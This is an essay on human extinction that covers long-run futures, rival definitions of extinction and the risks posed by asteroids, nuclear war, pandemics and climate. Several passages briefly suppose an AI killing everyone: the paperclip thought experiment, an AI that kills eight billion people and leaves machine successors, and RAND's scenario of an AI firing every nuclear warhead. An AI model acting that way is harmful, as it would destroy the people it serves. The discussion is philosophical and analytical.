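# Human extinction as a permanent state: what it means, how it could happen, and whether it is the worst outcome

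## Permanent states and how their value is compared

Human extinction is the state in which all humans are dead. Writers sometimes use the term more broadly or narrowly, mainly because they disagree about whether beings descended from humans would still count. Humanity might also end up permanently in other bad states, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, a worldwide tyranny, or a future that consists mostly of suffering. Many people who study the very long run rank extinction as the worst of these outcomes or close to it. Others think some of the other states are worse, and a few doubt that the absence of humans is bad at all.

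### The long-run alternatives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts humanity's possible futures into four patterns: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, worldwide civilisation breaks down and recovers in an endless cycle. In a plateau, technology levels off near its present level or somewhat above it and stays there. In posthumanity, technology or wealth reaches a level that radically changes the human condition, whether or not anyone alters human biology.

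Unless humans last forever, they will die out at some point, as an estimated 99.9% of all species have. The worry is therefore about premature extinction, which comes long before natural limits would have ended humanity. Bostrom considered only roughly the next hundred thousand years, whereas Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years.

Bostrom doubted that recurrent collapse could go on indefinitely. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and each round carries some chance of ending the cycle through posthumanity or extinction. If that chance is 1% per round, the cycle has a 37% chance of lasting a hundred rounds (0.99^100) and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. A plateau is somewhat more sustainable, since a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might maintain it.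 A posthuman civilisation could return to the human condition. Bostrom wrote of the remaining pattern, extinction, that "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct."

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) classifies possible futures by their trajectory, the path that some measure of civilisation, such as population or quality of life, follows over the whole period in which civilisation could exist. On a status quo trajectory, life stays broadly recognisable. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do serious harm. On a technological transformation trajectory, technology puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course, and on an astronomical trajectory, civilisation expands beyond Earth. The classes overlap, since a technological breakthrough could cause a catastrophe. Baum and colleagues expect the status quo to end eventually,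 if only because the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable.

Extinction is the easiest of these curves to draw, because population and quality of life fall to zero and stay there. But Baum and colleagues define "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to people now alive, including one run by machines, so their curve could stay well above zero even if all humans were dead.

The choice of what to plot is partly ethical. Someone who cares about total wellbeing would measure the area under the curve, which depends on both its height and its length, while someone who cares about the average person's quality of life has much less reason to track population.

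### Why duration counts for so much

A permanent state is a condition that the world never leaves once in it. A persistent state tends to last a very long time but may end. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defines persistent states formally. The set *S* contains every way the world could be at a single moment, specified down to the finest detail, and history is a path through *S*. A subset *A* of *S* is a persistent state if, given how the universe behaves, the expected time that a world in *A* will remain there is extremely long.

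They call the non-existence of humanity a persistent state "par excellence", because the chance that humans would evolve a second time is minuscule. Less obviously, the existence of humanity qualifies too. It may end, but its expected duration is vast. (Like Baum and colleagues they use "human" in a wide sense, which takes in descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not.)

Greaves and MacAskill use the definition to answer the objection that, because the effects of most actions fade, the effects of anything done now will probably be gone long before the far future. They reply that there is an exception when the world may settle into either of two persistent states, one much better than the other, and somebody can now change how likely each is. The effect of that action lasts as long as the state does.

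Even a small difference in value can add up to a great deal if it lasts long enough. For example, one disaster might destroy 1,000 units of value once, after which the world recovers completely, while another destroys 1 unit a year for a million years. After one year, the first disaster has done a thousand times as much damage as the second. After a thousand years, the two losses are equal. After a million years, the second has reached 1,000,000 units, a thousand times the first.

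This sum depends on the loss lasting. If the slow loss has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts a hundred years on average and adds up to about 100 units, a tenth of the loss from the one-off disaster. The slow loss is larger on average only if its yearly chance of ending is below 0.1%. Much of the argument about the long run is therefore about whether a given bad condition could end. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research group Forethought, responds to the washing-out objection by looking for other effects about as persistent as extinction.

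The comparison also depends on counting a unit of value the same whenever it occurs. Baum and colleagues point out that some ethical theories discount future value. Even at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the million units shrink to about 1,000, and the two disasters are equal. A yearly discount has the same mathematical effect as a yearly chance that the loss will stop. Greaves and MacAskill apply no discount and add near and far value together.

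### Expected value and the zero point

Nobody knows which of these states will come about, so a decision that affects the long run is a choice between gambles. The usual way to evaluate a gamble is by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, gives an example of this method. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Without one, the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A world government would eliminate that risk, but authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If extinction has a value of 0 and a free, surviving civilisation has a value of 100, the expected value without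 a world government is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. With one, the value is 95 for certain, so on these numbers humanity does better to accept the 1% risk.

Some readers will doubt the 5%, since it is hard to see how anyone would measure it. Others will object to treating a chance of killing everyone as one more term in a sum. Expected value reasoning has a more serious problem when a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines the whole decision. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their own argument may fail without a controversial assumption about very small probabilities.

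Setting extinction at 0 in the example is a convention. If we subtract 50 from every value, extinction stands at −50, free survival at 50 and survival under the world government at 45. The gamble is now worth 0.01 × (−50) + 0.99 × 50 = 49, against 45, so the gap is still 4 and the ranking is the same. Only differences in value matter to the choice, and these don't depend on where zero is set, just as the difference between two temperatures doesn't depend on where the scale begins. Percentages do depend on it. The fall from 100 to 95 is a loss of 5%, while the same fall, relabelled as 50 to 45, is a loss of 10%. Calling one future "half as good" as another therefore assumes a particular zero.

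Extinction is a convenient zero point for comparing the value of permanent states. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe, which is zero if there is no such life. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a forum essay, also sets the value of near-term extinction at 0 and asks what percentage of the value of the best feasible future humanity should expect to get.

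What a scale counts can matter more than where its zero is set. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two scales that both run from 0 for near-term extinction to 1 for no catastrophe. One counts only people now alive, so a disaster that kills a quarter of them lowers it to 0.75. The other counts current and future lives together, so it falls to 0.75 only if the disaster reduces that total by a quarter. If the population soon recovers, this second scale barely changes.

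Baum and colleagues allow for trajectories whose value falls below zero, and suggest that the world's total may already be negative if one includes farm animals, many of which suffer in factory farms. Assigning extinction a value of zero does not settle how many possible futures are better or worse than extinction.

### Whose wellbeing counts

On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing there is in total across all the lives it contains. A new happy life counts as much as an equal gain in wellbeing for someone already alive. Greaves and MacAskill use this view for their main calculation, although they argue that their conclusion also holds on several others. They also assume that people's lives have clearly positive welfare on average. If so, humanity's existence is better than its absence at any given time, and the difference becomes astronomical because both states last so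 long. If average welfare were clearly negative instead, the same view would favour extinction.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. A catastrophe that killed everybody would still be terrible, since billions of people would lose the rest of their lives. But the absence of later generations would not make it worse, because people who never exist cannot suffer a loss. Strict adherents ignore additional people altogether, while moderate ones give them less weight. Some hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral.

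A simplified case shows how the total view and the person-affecting view differ. Eight billion people are alive, and each will have a long, good life worth 50 units of wellbeing. In outcome A, they all freely choose to have no children, and humanity ends peacefully with the last of them. In outcome B, their lives are equally good, and another eight billion people follow them, also with 50 units each. On the total view, A is worth 400 billion units and B is worth 800 billion, so A is far worse. A defender of the person-affecting view would reply that A is not worse, because it is not worse for anyone. The first eight billion have equally good lives either way, and A cannot be worse for the second eight billion because in A they never exist.

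The case is artificial, since a world without children would probably be hard on its last inhabitants, but assuming otherwise isolates the question in dispute. Better estimates of probability or duration would not settle that question. Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone raises the same question.

### A recent idea

Most Western thinkers before the nineteenth century would have considered this discussion irrelevant, because they did not believe that humanity could disappear permanently. Some ancient Greeks expected it to disappear temporarily. Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), an essay on the history of the idea, gives the example of Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, who knew of marine fossils on Mediterranean islands and concluded that Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. He believed that each wet phase kills all humans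 and that they return each time. Christianity then made even temporary extinction almost unthinkable, because Christians believed that each human being was immortal and that God's final reckoning between good and evil could not happen without people to judge.

People also assumed that whatever nature loses will return in time. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) traces this belief from antiquity. The historian Arthur Lovejoy named one form of it the principle of plenitude, which holds that every genuine possibility comes about eventually, so a vanished species will return. The belief outlasted the first evidence against it. Edmond Halley thought that comets had wiped out life on Earth several times, but Moynihan recounts that he saw each destruction as part of an unending cycle in which civilisations return. The geologist Charles Lyell supposed that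 the iguanodon might one day reappear in the woods, even though the fossil evidence for extinct species was already undeniable when he wrote.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, add that scientists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons, and that many set humans apart from the rest of nature until Darwin. Scientists also agreed on nothing that could kill everyone until the 1850s, when physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Sun would burn out and Earth would freeze. Historians differ on when the change came. The Salon essay places it in the nineteenth century and Moynihan in the eighteenth, but he is dating the idea's first appearance. A few writers were early. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if Earth were destroyed, the human species would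 vanish with it irreversibly. Lyell accepted the idea only in the late 1850s, when he conceded in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals".

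## What counts as human extinction

If extinction means the same thing for humans as for other animals, the obvious definition is the one biologists use for any species. Humans will be extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies, just as the dodo became extinct when the last dodo died. The EA Forum's reference page *Human extinction* gives roughly this definition. It is easy to apply, and people can accept it while disagreeing about whether extinction would be bad.

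This definition does not require that humans stay gone, so it implies that Xenophanes, who expected humans to return after each wet phase, believed in a long series of human extinctions. Modern writers usually mean a permanent disappearance. They disagree about whether humanity could end while people are still alive and whether it could continue after everyone has died.

### When people survive but humanity may not

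In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that the biological definition misses what philosophers usually mean. They tend to write about "humanity" as something more than the people alive at a given time, which would remain the same thing even if entirely different people made it up. She compares it to a forest, which outlasts its trees but needs new ones. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines generations that follow one another without knowing that any came before, so each has to start from scratch. The species would survive, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be gone.

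Finneron-Burns adds three cases. In the first, which she calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their physical needs and have children but cannot rebuild the population. She doubts that anyone working to prevent extinction would take comfort in hearing that a few happy people had survived, even though on the total view a few good lives are better than none.

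In The Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. Human bodies live on, but without complex language, art or science. Parfit described people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and great value in the highest achievements of science, art and moral progress. Finneron-Burns argues that these people should consider this outcome no better than extinction, because the achievements stop either way. In the third case, Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. She suspects that most people would not say humanity had survived.

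One can accept all of these reactions and still doubt the conclusion. Someone may think that a planet with two doomed survivors is as great a loss as an empty one without thinking that humanity is already extinct. Finneron-Burns recognises this alternative when she discusses Hell on Earth, a case that fits two readings equally well. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, in which case humanity has ended, or it might be what makes humanity valuable, in which case humanity still exists but is no longer worth preserving.

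Defining humanity by its abilities and achievements raises a further difficulty, because humanity could then continue without any human beings if others had those abilities and achievements. Everyone might upload their mind, which means transferring it from the brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes along with its memories, values and consciousness. Or conscious artificial intelligence might take over after humans are gone. Either population could reason, make discoveries and enjoy a culture, perhaps for longer and with less pain than humans do.

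Finneron-Burns rejects that result by adding a requirement. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She explains why bodies should matter by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the cosmos, it may make no difference which species thinks and creates, but it can matter to us that our own kind does, because we feel kinship with it. On her definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases, and also if machines replace people, even if the machines can do everything people can.

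This definition has strange consequences. In Hell on Earth, humanity would be extinct while billions of people were alive, and a revolution that overthrew the tyranny would presumably bring it back. The definition is also vague, because it leaves open how many people must flourish and how well. Finneron-Burns makes a similar objection to the biological definition, that nobody can say how many humans make up humanity, just as nobody can say how many grains make a heap. But a biologist can answer that one human is enough, so the problem arises only for definitions that require more than a single survivor.

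### Greaves's two definitions

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, widens the biological definition of extinction, which Finneron-Burns narrows. She starts with a candidate definition on which an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species, and then changes almost every part of it.

Her first change is to require that the extinction be premature, because no one could prevent humanity from ending at the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will remain.

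The word "species" is also a problem. Greaves argues that the replacement of humans need not be a catastrophe, provided that the newcomers have the traits that made humans special. She thinks humans are special, even from an impartial point of view, because they are both sentient and intelligent to an unusual degree. They have a greater capacity for wellbeing than most other species, and they alone have developed technology that allowed huge rises in population and living standards and might one day take them beyond Earth. Descendants who had evolved into a new species could have both traits, as could genetically enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligence, or a competing animal species that had mutated and taken over.

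This suggests replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". But if people settled other planets and lived equally well there before Earth became uninhabitable, an empty Earth would be no catastrophe, because location has no moral importance in itself. Greaves still keeps some reference to Earth, because if all life from Earth died out while an unrelated alien civilisation flourished in a distant part of the universe, the aliens would not make the loss any smaller. She is concerned with how much value is lost, whatever its share of the universe's total.

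Her second candidate is therefore "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Intelligent" has to mean about as intelligent as humans. Chimpanzees are sentient and fairly clever, and if they counted as intelligent, every human could die without an extinction in this sense, as long as chimpanzees survived.

The word "sentient" also makes a difference. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote in *Democratising Risk*, mentions only "Earth-originating intelligent life". Suppose unconscious machines replaced humans and outlived all other intelligent life on Earth. Under Bostrom's definition, we would have to decide whether the machines are a form of life. Under Greaves's definition, extinction would clearly have occurred. She adds in a note that even this need not be an existential catastrophe, since the machines might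 create many other beings with good lives.

Greaves finds extinction too narrow a basis for defining existential catastrophe, because a permanent tyranny or an unrecoverable collapse might be about as bad. She keeps premature extinction as a benchmark, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She acknowledges that this definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would itself be enormously bad, which some people deny.

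Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study how humans might die out separately from the question of what would be good or bad about it. They object that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values. For example, Bostrom's account puts a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years, but without major technological progress, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would reject this.

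Greaves's second definition is less open to this complaint than Bostrom's because it doesn't require technological progress. But it includes sentience and intelligence because she thinks they matter morally, and Finneron-Burns's definition includes flourishing for a similar reason. Both definitions therefore rely on judgments about value that aren't needed to determine whether all humans are dead.

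### Torres's types of extinction

Another way to avoid confusion is to give each sense its own name. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six types of extinction and explains three of them:

- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out, never returns and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** humans have successors, but the successors lack something that they ought to have.

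According to Torres, most people think of human extinction as terminal extinction. In a discussion at Daily Nous, *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres notes that most of a survey on the subject also assumes this sense. But on the standard Christian account, the end of the world would not be terminal extinction, because people whom God resurrects are still human.

If genetic engineering produced a new posthuman species over one or two generations and the remaining *Homo sapiens* later died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. If humans left behind only machines without conscious experience, and a successor must be conscious to be worth having, that would be normative extinction. Many of the people Torres criticises would consider this no better than leaving nothing behind.

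Torres also applies the scheme to a familiar thought experiment, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. This is terminal extinction, because *Homo sapiens* is gone, and normative extinction, because a successor that only makes paperclips lacks whatever would have given the future its value. It is not final extinction, because the AI is a successor. Torres describes a successor as anything that comes after us. Taken literally, that would include any cockroaches that outlived humanity, which would make final extinction very hard to achieve. The examples make more sense if successors must be descended from humans or created by them.

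In *La dictadura del futuro*, a Spanish essay on Torres's book about human extinction, Mantella (2026) reduces the scheme to two types. Phyletic extinction is the end of the species, and normative extinction is the loss of whatever properties we consider important. Each can happen without the other. If people's minds continued as software, the species could end while those properties survived. In the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, *Homo sapiens* survives but has lost its humanity. Mantella suggests that a worsening climate might one day leave people living in a way that we would not recognise as fully human, although an anthropologist could still identify their skeletons as human.

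The Stupid Virus scenario is a normative extinction in Mantella's sense, because reason has disappeared, but not in Torres's sense, at least on the definition above, because humans still exist and have no successors.

Mantella suspects that hardly anyone in the Western world would mind leaving the species behind if they could keep the ability to feel, think, speak and judge. But Finneron-Burns suspects that many people would insist on intelligence and culture in human bodies. Neither writer offers survey evidence.

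### Going extinct and being extinct

The word "extinction" is also ambiguous under all of these definitions, because it can mean the process of going extinct or the state of being extinct. The process consists of events in people's lives, such as early death, pain, grief or the decision not to have children, and it might take an afternoon or several centuries. The state begins when the last person dies, so nobody is alive to experience it.

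The same state can result from very different processes. If everyone freely chose to have no children, as in the case from the first section, humanity would end without anyone dying early. A nuclear war could lead to the same state by killing billions. To isolate the importance of the state, Greaves equates the value of humanity's future with the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This excludes the suffering involved in a real extinction.

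Disputes about successors concern the state of extinction, not the process of dying out. Suppose an artificial intelligence kills eight billion people and then builds a civilisation of conscious, happy machines. This is extinction on the biological definition but not on Greaves's second definition. Either way, the process is as terrible for the eight billion as it would have been if the machine had left no successors. Someone who accepts Greaves's second definition can condemn the killing as strongly as anyone, but not on the grounds that it caused extinction. Philosophers are deeply divided on the separate question of whether the state adds anything to the badness of the process.

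### Five test cases

The table applies five of the definitions to cases where their results might differ. In every case, the change happens early enough to be premature, and any successors are intelligent and sentient. In the first three cases, no *Homo sapiens* remains at the end. "Yes" means the case counts as extinction under that definition.

| Case | Last *Homo sapiens* has died | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | End of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
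|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual evolution into a new species | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Uploaded minds | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Artificial successors | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen embryos, no living adult | Depends on whether an embryo is a living human | Only if no human ever grows from them | Only if no human ever grows from them and there are no successors | Only if no such life ever returns | Yes, while they stay frozen |
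| A last group too small to reproduce | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Yes |

Over many generations, *Homo sapiens* could disappear by gradually evolving into another species. Every child would belong to the same species as its parents, nobody would die early, and no one could name the day on which the last *Homo sapiens* died. Finneron-Burns notes that most scholars of existential risk would probably not consider humanity extinct in this case. Her own definition gives no clear answer, because it depends on which bodies are human. She says that in science a human is any member of the genus *Homo*, and she limits the word to *Homo sapiens* only because the other species in the genus have died out. If a new *Homo* species appeared, that reason would no longer apply.

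Uploading and artificial replacement have the same entries in every column, but they may differ in how many people die. If an upload is the same person as the human it came from, everyone may survive in a new form even though the biological species ends. If it is only a copy, everyone who uploaded has died. The five definitions can't settle this because none of them includes a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. The question does not arise for artificial successors, because nobody claims that a newly built machine is one of the people it replaced.

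If only frozen embryos remained, humans would be terminally extinct only if they stayed absent forever. The embryos could not think or feel, and without adults, only a machine or some other outside help could bring them to birth. If that happened a thousand years later, humans would have been absent in the meantime but not terminally extinct. An observer during that time could not know whether the absence was temporary or permanent. And if intelligent machines were looking after the freezer, they might qualify as successors, which would rule out final extinction even if the embryos never developed.

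The last group raises the question of when extinction begins. Suppose that twelve people survive, all of them too old to have children. On most of the definitions, humanity is not yet extinct, but it will be within a few decades unless someone finds another way to produce children. Finneron-Burns counts humanity as extinct even when the only survivors are a couple who can still have children, so she would say it is already extinct here. How small a group can be and still recover is a question for biology.

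### Two people who oppose extinction

People who define human extinction differently can all oppose it and still want conflicting things. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both sign a petition against human extinction. Ruth wants *Homo sapiens* to survive, while Daniel accepts Greaves's second definition and wants intelligent, sentient life from Earth to last as long as possible.

Their governments then propose a worldwide ban on conscious machines and on genetic changes that might create a new species. Ruth supports the ban because she fears such beings would eventually replace humans. Daniel opposes it because he thinks biological humans are too fragile to travel between the stars, so if they never create tougher successors, everything that came from Earth will die with Earth. Each believes the other's policy would cause extinction. If the ban fails and, centuries later, the last human dies in a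 galaxy full of contented machines, only Ruth's fear will have come true.

Real people can disagree just as widely. Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", so he might regard Ruth's ban as one of the disasters to be avoided. Torres sees the same ambiguity in a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published in May 2023. The statement, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" but did not define extinction. According to Torres, the main impetus behind it came from overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose followers care about final and normative extinction, not the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

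Torres is a fierce critic of these movements, and the evidence for the claim about motives is indirect. It consists largely of prominent members' writings and Torres's report that at least 90% of the center's funding came from the same community. Torres accepts that not every signatory belongs to that community. A signatory could also believe that good successors would be an improvement and still be horrified at a machine killing everyone now alive.

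For many of the dangers people worry about, the choice of definition makes no practical difference. If a pandemic killed every human next year and left no successors, Ruth and Daniel would both call it extinction and could work together to prevent it, though they would disagree about whether to build successors.

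## How every human could die, and how likely that is

A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be by far the worst event in history, but about 830,000 of today's 8.3 billion people would survive it. Even if it killed 99.99999%, about 830 people would be left. Humans would become extinct only if these survivors also died without leaving enough children to replace them.

A species' minimum viable population is the smallest group that has a good chance of lasting for a given time. Nobody knows the exact figure for humans. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND who led a 2025 study of whether AI could kill everyone, suggests in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A smaller group might also recover, but it would need luck. Its members would soon have to have children with relatives,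 and ordinary accidents would matter far more. One failed harvest could kill everyone in a village of fifty, and if a group has only five births in a generation, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five babies are the same sex.

Recovery also depends on where the survivors are. If a disaster killed 99.99% of people at random, a town of 50,000 would have about five survivors, who might never meet anyone else, while a city of ten million would have about a thousand. Real disasters would kill less evenly. A disease might kill almost everyone on a continent but never reach a distant island, whose people would still have their families, boats and gardens. The islanders would have a much better chance of recovering than the same number of strangers scattered across the world.

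### Three stages on the way to extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: something starts to do damage, the damage grows into a global catastrophe, and the catastrophe reaches everyone. A layer of defence blocks most threats at each stage. Prevention stops disasters from starting, response contains them before they become global, and resilience keeps some people alive through global catastrophes.

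To get the chance of extinction, we multiply the chances that each layer fails. Suppose a type of disaster has a 10% chance of starting this century, a 20% chance of going global if it starts, and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it goes global. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. *Defense in depth*, a reference entry on the idea, points out that this is true whatever the number's starting size. Cutting the last number from 1% to 0.5% therefore lowers the chance of extinction as much as cutting the first from 10% to 5%.

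The third number is the hardest to estimate because no disaster has ever tested the third layer. It also applies only to disasters that get past the first two layers, which are likely to be unusually severe.

The people most likely to survive a global catastrophe include islanders, the staff of polar research stations, submarine crews and the few peoples who avoid contact with outsiders. Governments could add to their number by building refuges with enough supplies to keep a group alive through a disaster. An island that no ship visits may escape a disease but not a darkened sky, and a bunker with three years of food is enough for a two-year famine. Neither an island nor a bunker would give much protection against an enemy searching for survivors.

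### Asteroids, volcanoes and the track record

The impact of an asteroid about ten kilometres wide 66 million years ago is the leading explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. If a similar asteroid hit today, most people would be too far away for the blast to kill them, but they could starve because dust and soot would block the sunlight that crops need. The last survivors would be people with large stores of food or a way of producing it in the dark. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on all the main threats, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) finds that some scholars think such an impact could kill everyone, while others expect a few populations to survive.

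A large asteroid is very unlikely to hit Earth soon. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The philosopher Toby Ord uses their work in *The Precipice* (2020) to put the chance that one will hit Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. An asteroid one or two kilometres wide would be much less likely to kill everyone than one ten kilometres wide.

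Very large volcanic eruptions also threaten people by cooling the planet and ruining harvests. More recent evidence suggests that the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago did not almost wipe out humans, as scientists once thought it had. Estimates of how often eruptions of that size happen range from once in 60,000 years to once in six million, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt a single one could cause extinction. Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are more dangerous and probably played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions. They begin only once every 20 to 30 million years, so the chance of one starting in a given century is at most about 1 in 200,000. Exploding stars close enough to strip away much of the ozone layer are even rarer.

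A total based on a list like this could leave out a natural danger that nobody has thought of. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) avoid this problem by using how long humans have survived to put an upper limit on the total natural risk. Suppose that the yearly chance of natural extinction, *r*, has been constant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)^200,000. This is about 1 in 10 if *r* is 1 in 87,000, but about 1 in 22,000 if *r* is 1 in 20,000. The yearly risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century.

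That figure is an upper limit, since a risk of one in ten million would fit the record even better. The 10% is the chance that humans would have survived if the risk had been 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk was that high. To estimate the second chance, we would also need to know how plausible we found such a risk before looking at the record.

The same calculation for the genus *Homo*, which is about ten times as old as our species, gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. But every other species in the genus has died out, so the longer record is reassuring only if we care about the genus surviving, rather than our own species.

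One objection to the method is that only survivors can use it. If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to examine their record, so anyone who uses the method will find that their own species has survived. A defender can reply that if the risk had been high, we should expect to find ourselves early in our species' history rather than 200,000 years into it. Craters and ancient lava also provide evidence about the risk, apart from human survival.

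Another objection, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from Seth Baum, is that people today may be more vulnerable to old threats than early humans were. Early humans did not depend on power grids or on food from other continents, so an eruption that did them little harm might do far more damage now. People who still live without those systems, though, might cope about as well as their ancestors did.

Humanity's track record of survival is almost useless for estimating the risk from new dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had a 2.8% chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of surviving this long. The record is therefore evidence only against a yearly risk of several percent, and hardly anyone believes the risk is that high. Advanced AI has an even shorter record.

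### Nuclear war and famine

The smoke from a nuclear war would be a greater danger to humanity than the explosions, which could not reach everyone because people live in too many places. If burning cities and oilfields sent enough smoke into the upper atmosphere, it would dim sunlight for years, and harvests would fail around the world. This effect is called nuclear winter.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, who estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Other modellers expect much less soot and a milder winter. Even the higher estimate leaves around 3 billion people alive. Extinction would require the cold to last until all stored food had run out, every fishing community had failed and no farmer anywhere could grow a crop, which nobody in the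 dispute over soot predicts.

RAND's team considered an even worse case, in which an AI fires all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team concluded enough people would probably survive to rebuild the population. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

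In October 2026, after three years of studying threats to health, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war as one of two dangers that could cause human extinction this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's warning that famine would affect "all regions of the world, including those far from the conflict itself". The commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010.

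The accidents and close calls are evidence about the first stage, how a war might start, but not about whether the last survivors would die. The commission's co-chair, Natalia Kanem, described the risk of extinction only as "non-zero", which is compatible with RAND's view that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

### Pandemics

Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Disease probably came closest to destroying the population of a whole continent when European colonists brought epidemics to the Americas. These epidemics killed about 90% of the people already living there, but millions of their descendants are alive today.

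To cause extinction by itself, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could do this. People might deliberately or accidentally release a disease worse than anything in nature, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is to cause extinction. Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the chance "extremely low" in 2017, though they did not rule it out. Ord's estimate for the next century is 1 in 30, but it includes existential catastrophes other than extinction.

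Many people who never caught the disease could also die. If enough workers were ill, dead or afraid to leave home, supplies of food, water and power would fail, and cities would quickly become unlivable. Communities that grow their own food would be much safer, and many of them are also the hardest for an infection to reach.

RAND's team regarded an engineered pandemic as a plausible extinction threat, but expected some communities to isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. Something would then have to kill those communities too. Staying isolated would be harder if the danger could spread without human carriers. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", a form of life that does not yet exist. They feared that it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, which would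 threaten an isolated community's crops and livestock even if it kept visitors out.

Few people would want to cause extinction even if they could. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks in the 1990s, is a standard example of a group with an apocalyptic ideology. Yet it hoped to spare several thousand of its own members, and going by RAND's figure, that might have been enough people for the species to recover.

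### Climate change

Climate change could kill huge numbers of people through heat, drought, famine and disease, but it is less clear how it could kill everyone. RAND judged that people would move to whatever places remained habitable, even near the poles.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, considers it likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C. Concern about extinction is mostly about less likely outcomes. In one model, carbon dioxide at around 1,300 parts per million, more than four times the pre-industrial level, breaks up the low clouds that reflect sunlight, which adds a further 8 °C of warming. The researchers who built the model stress that it is very uncertain.

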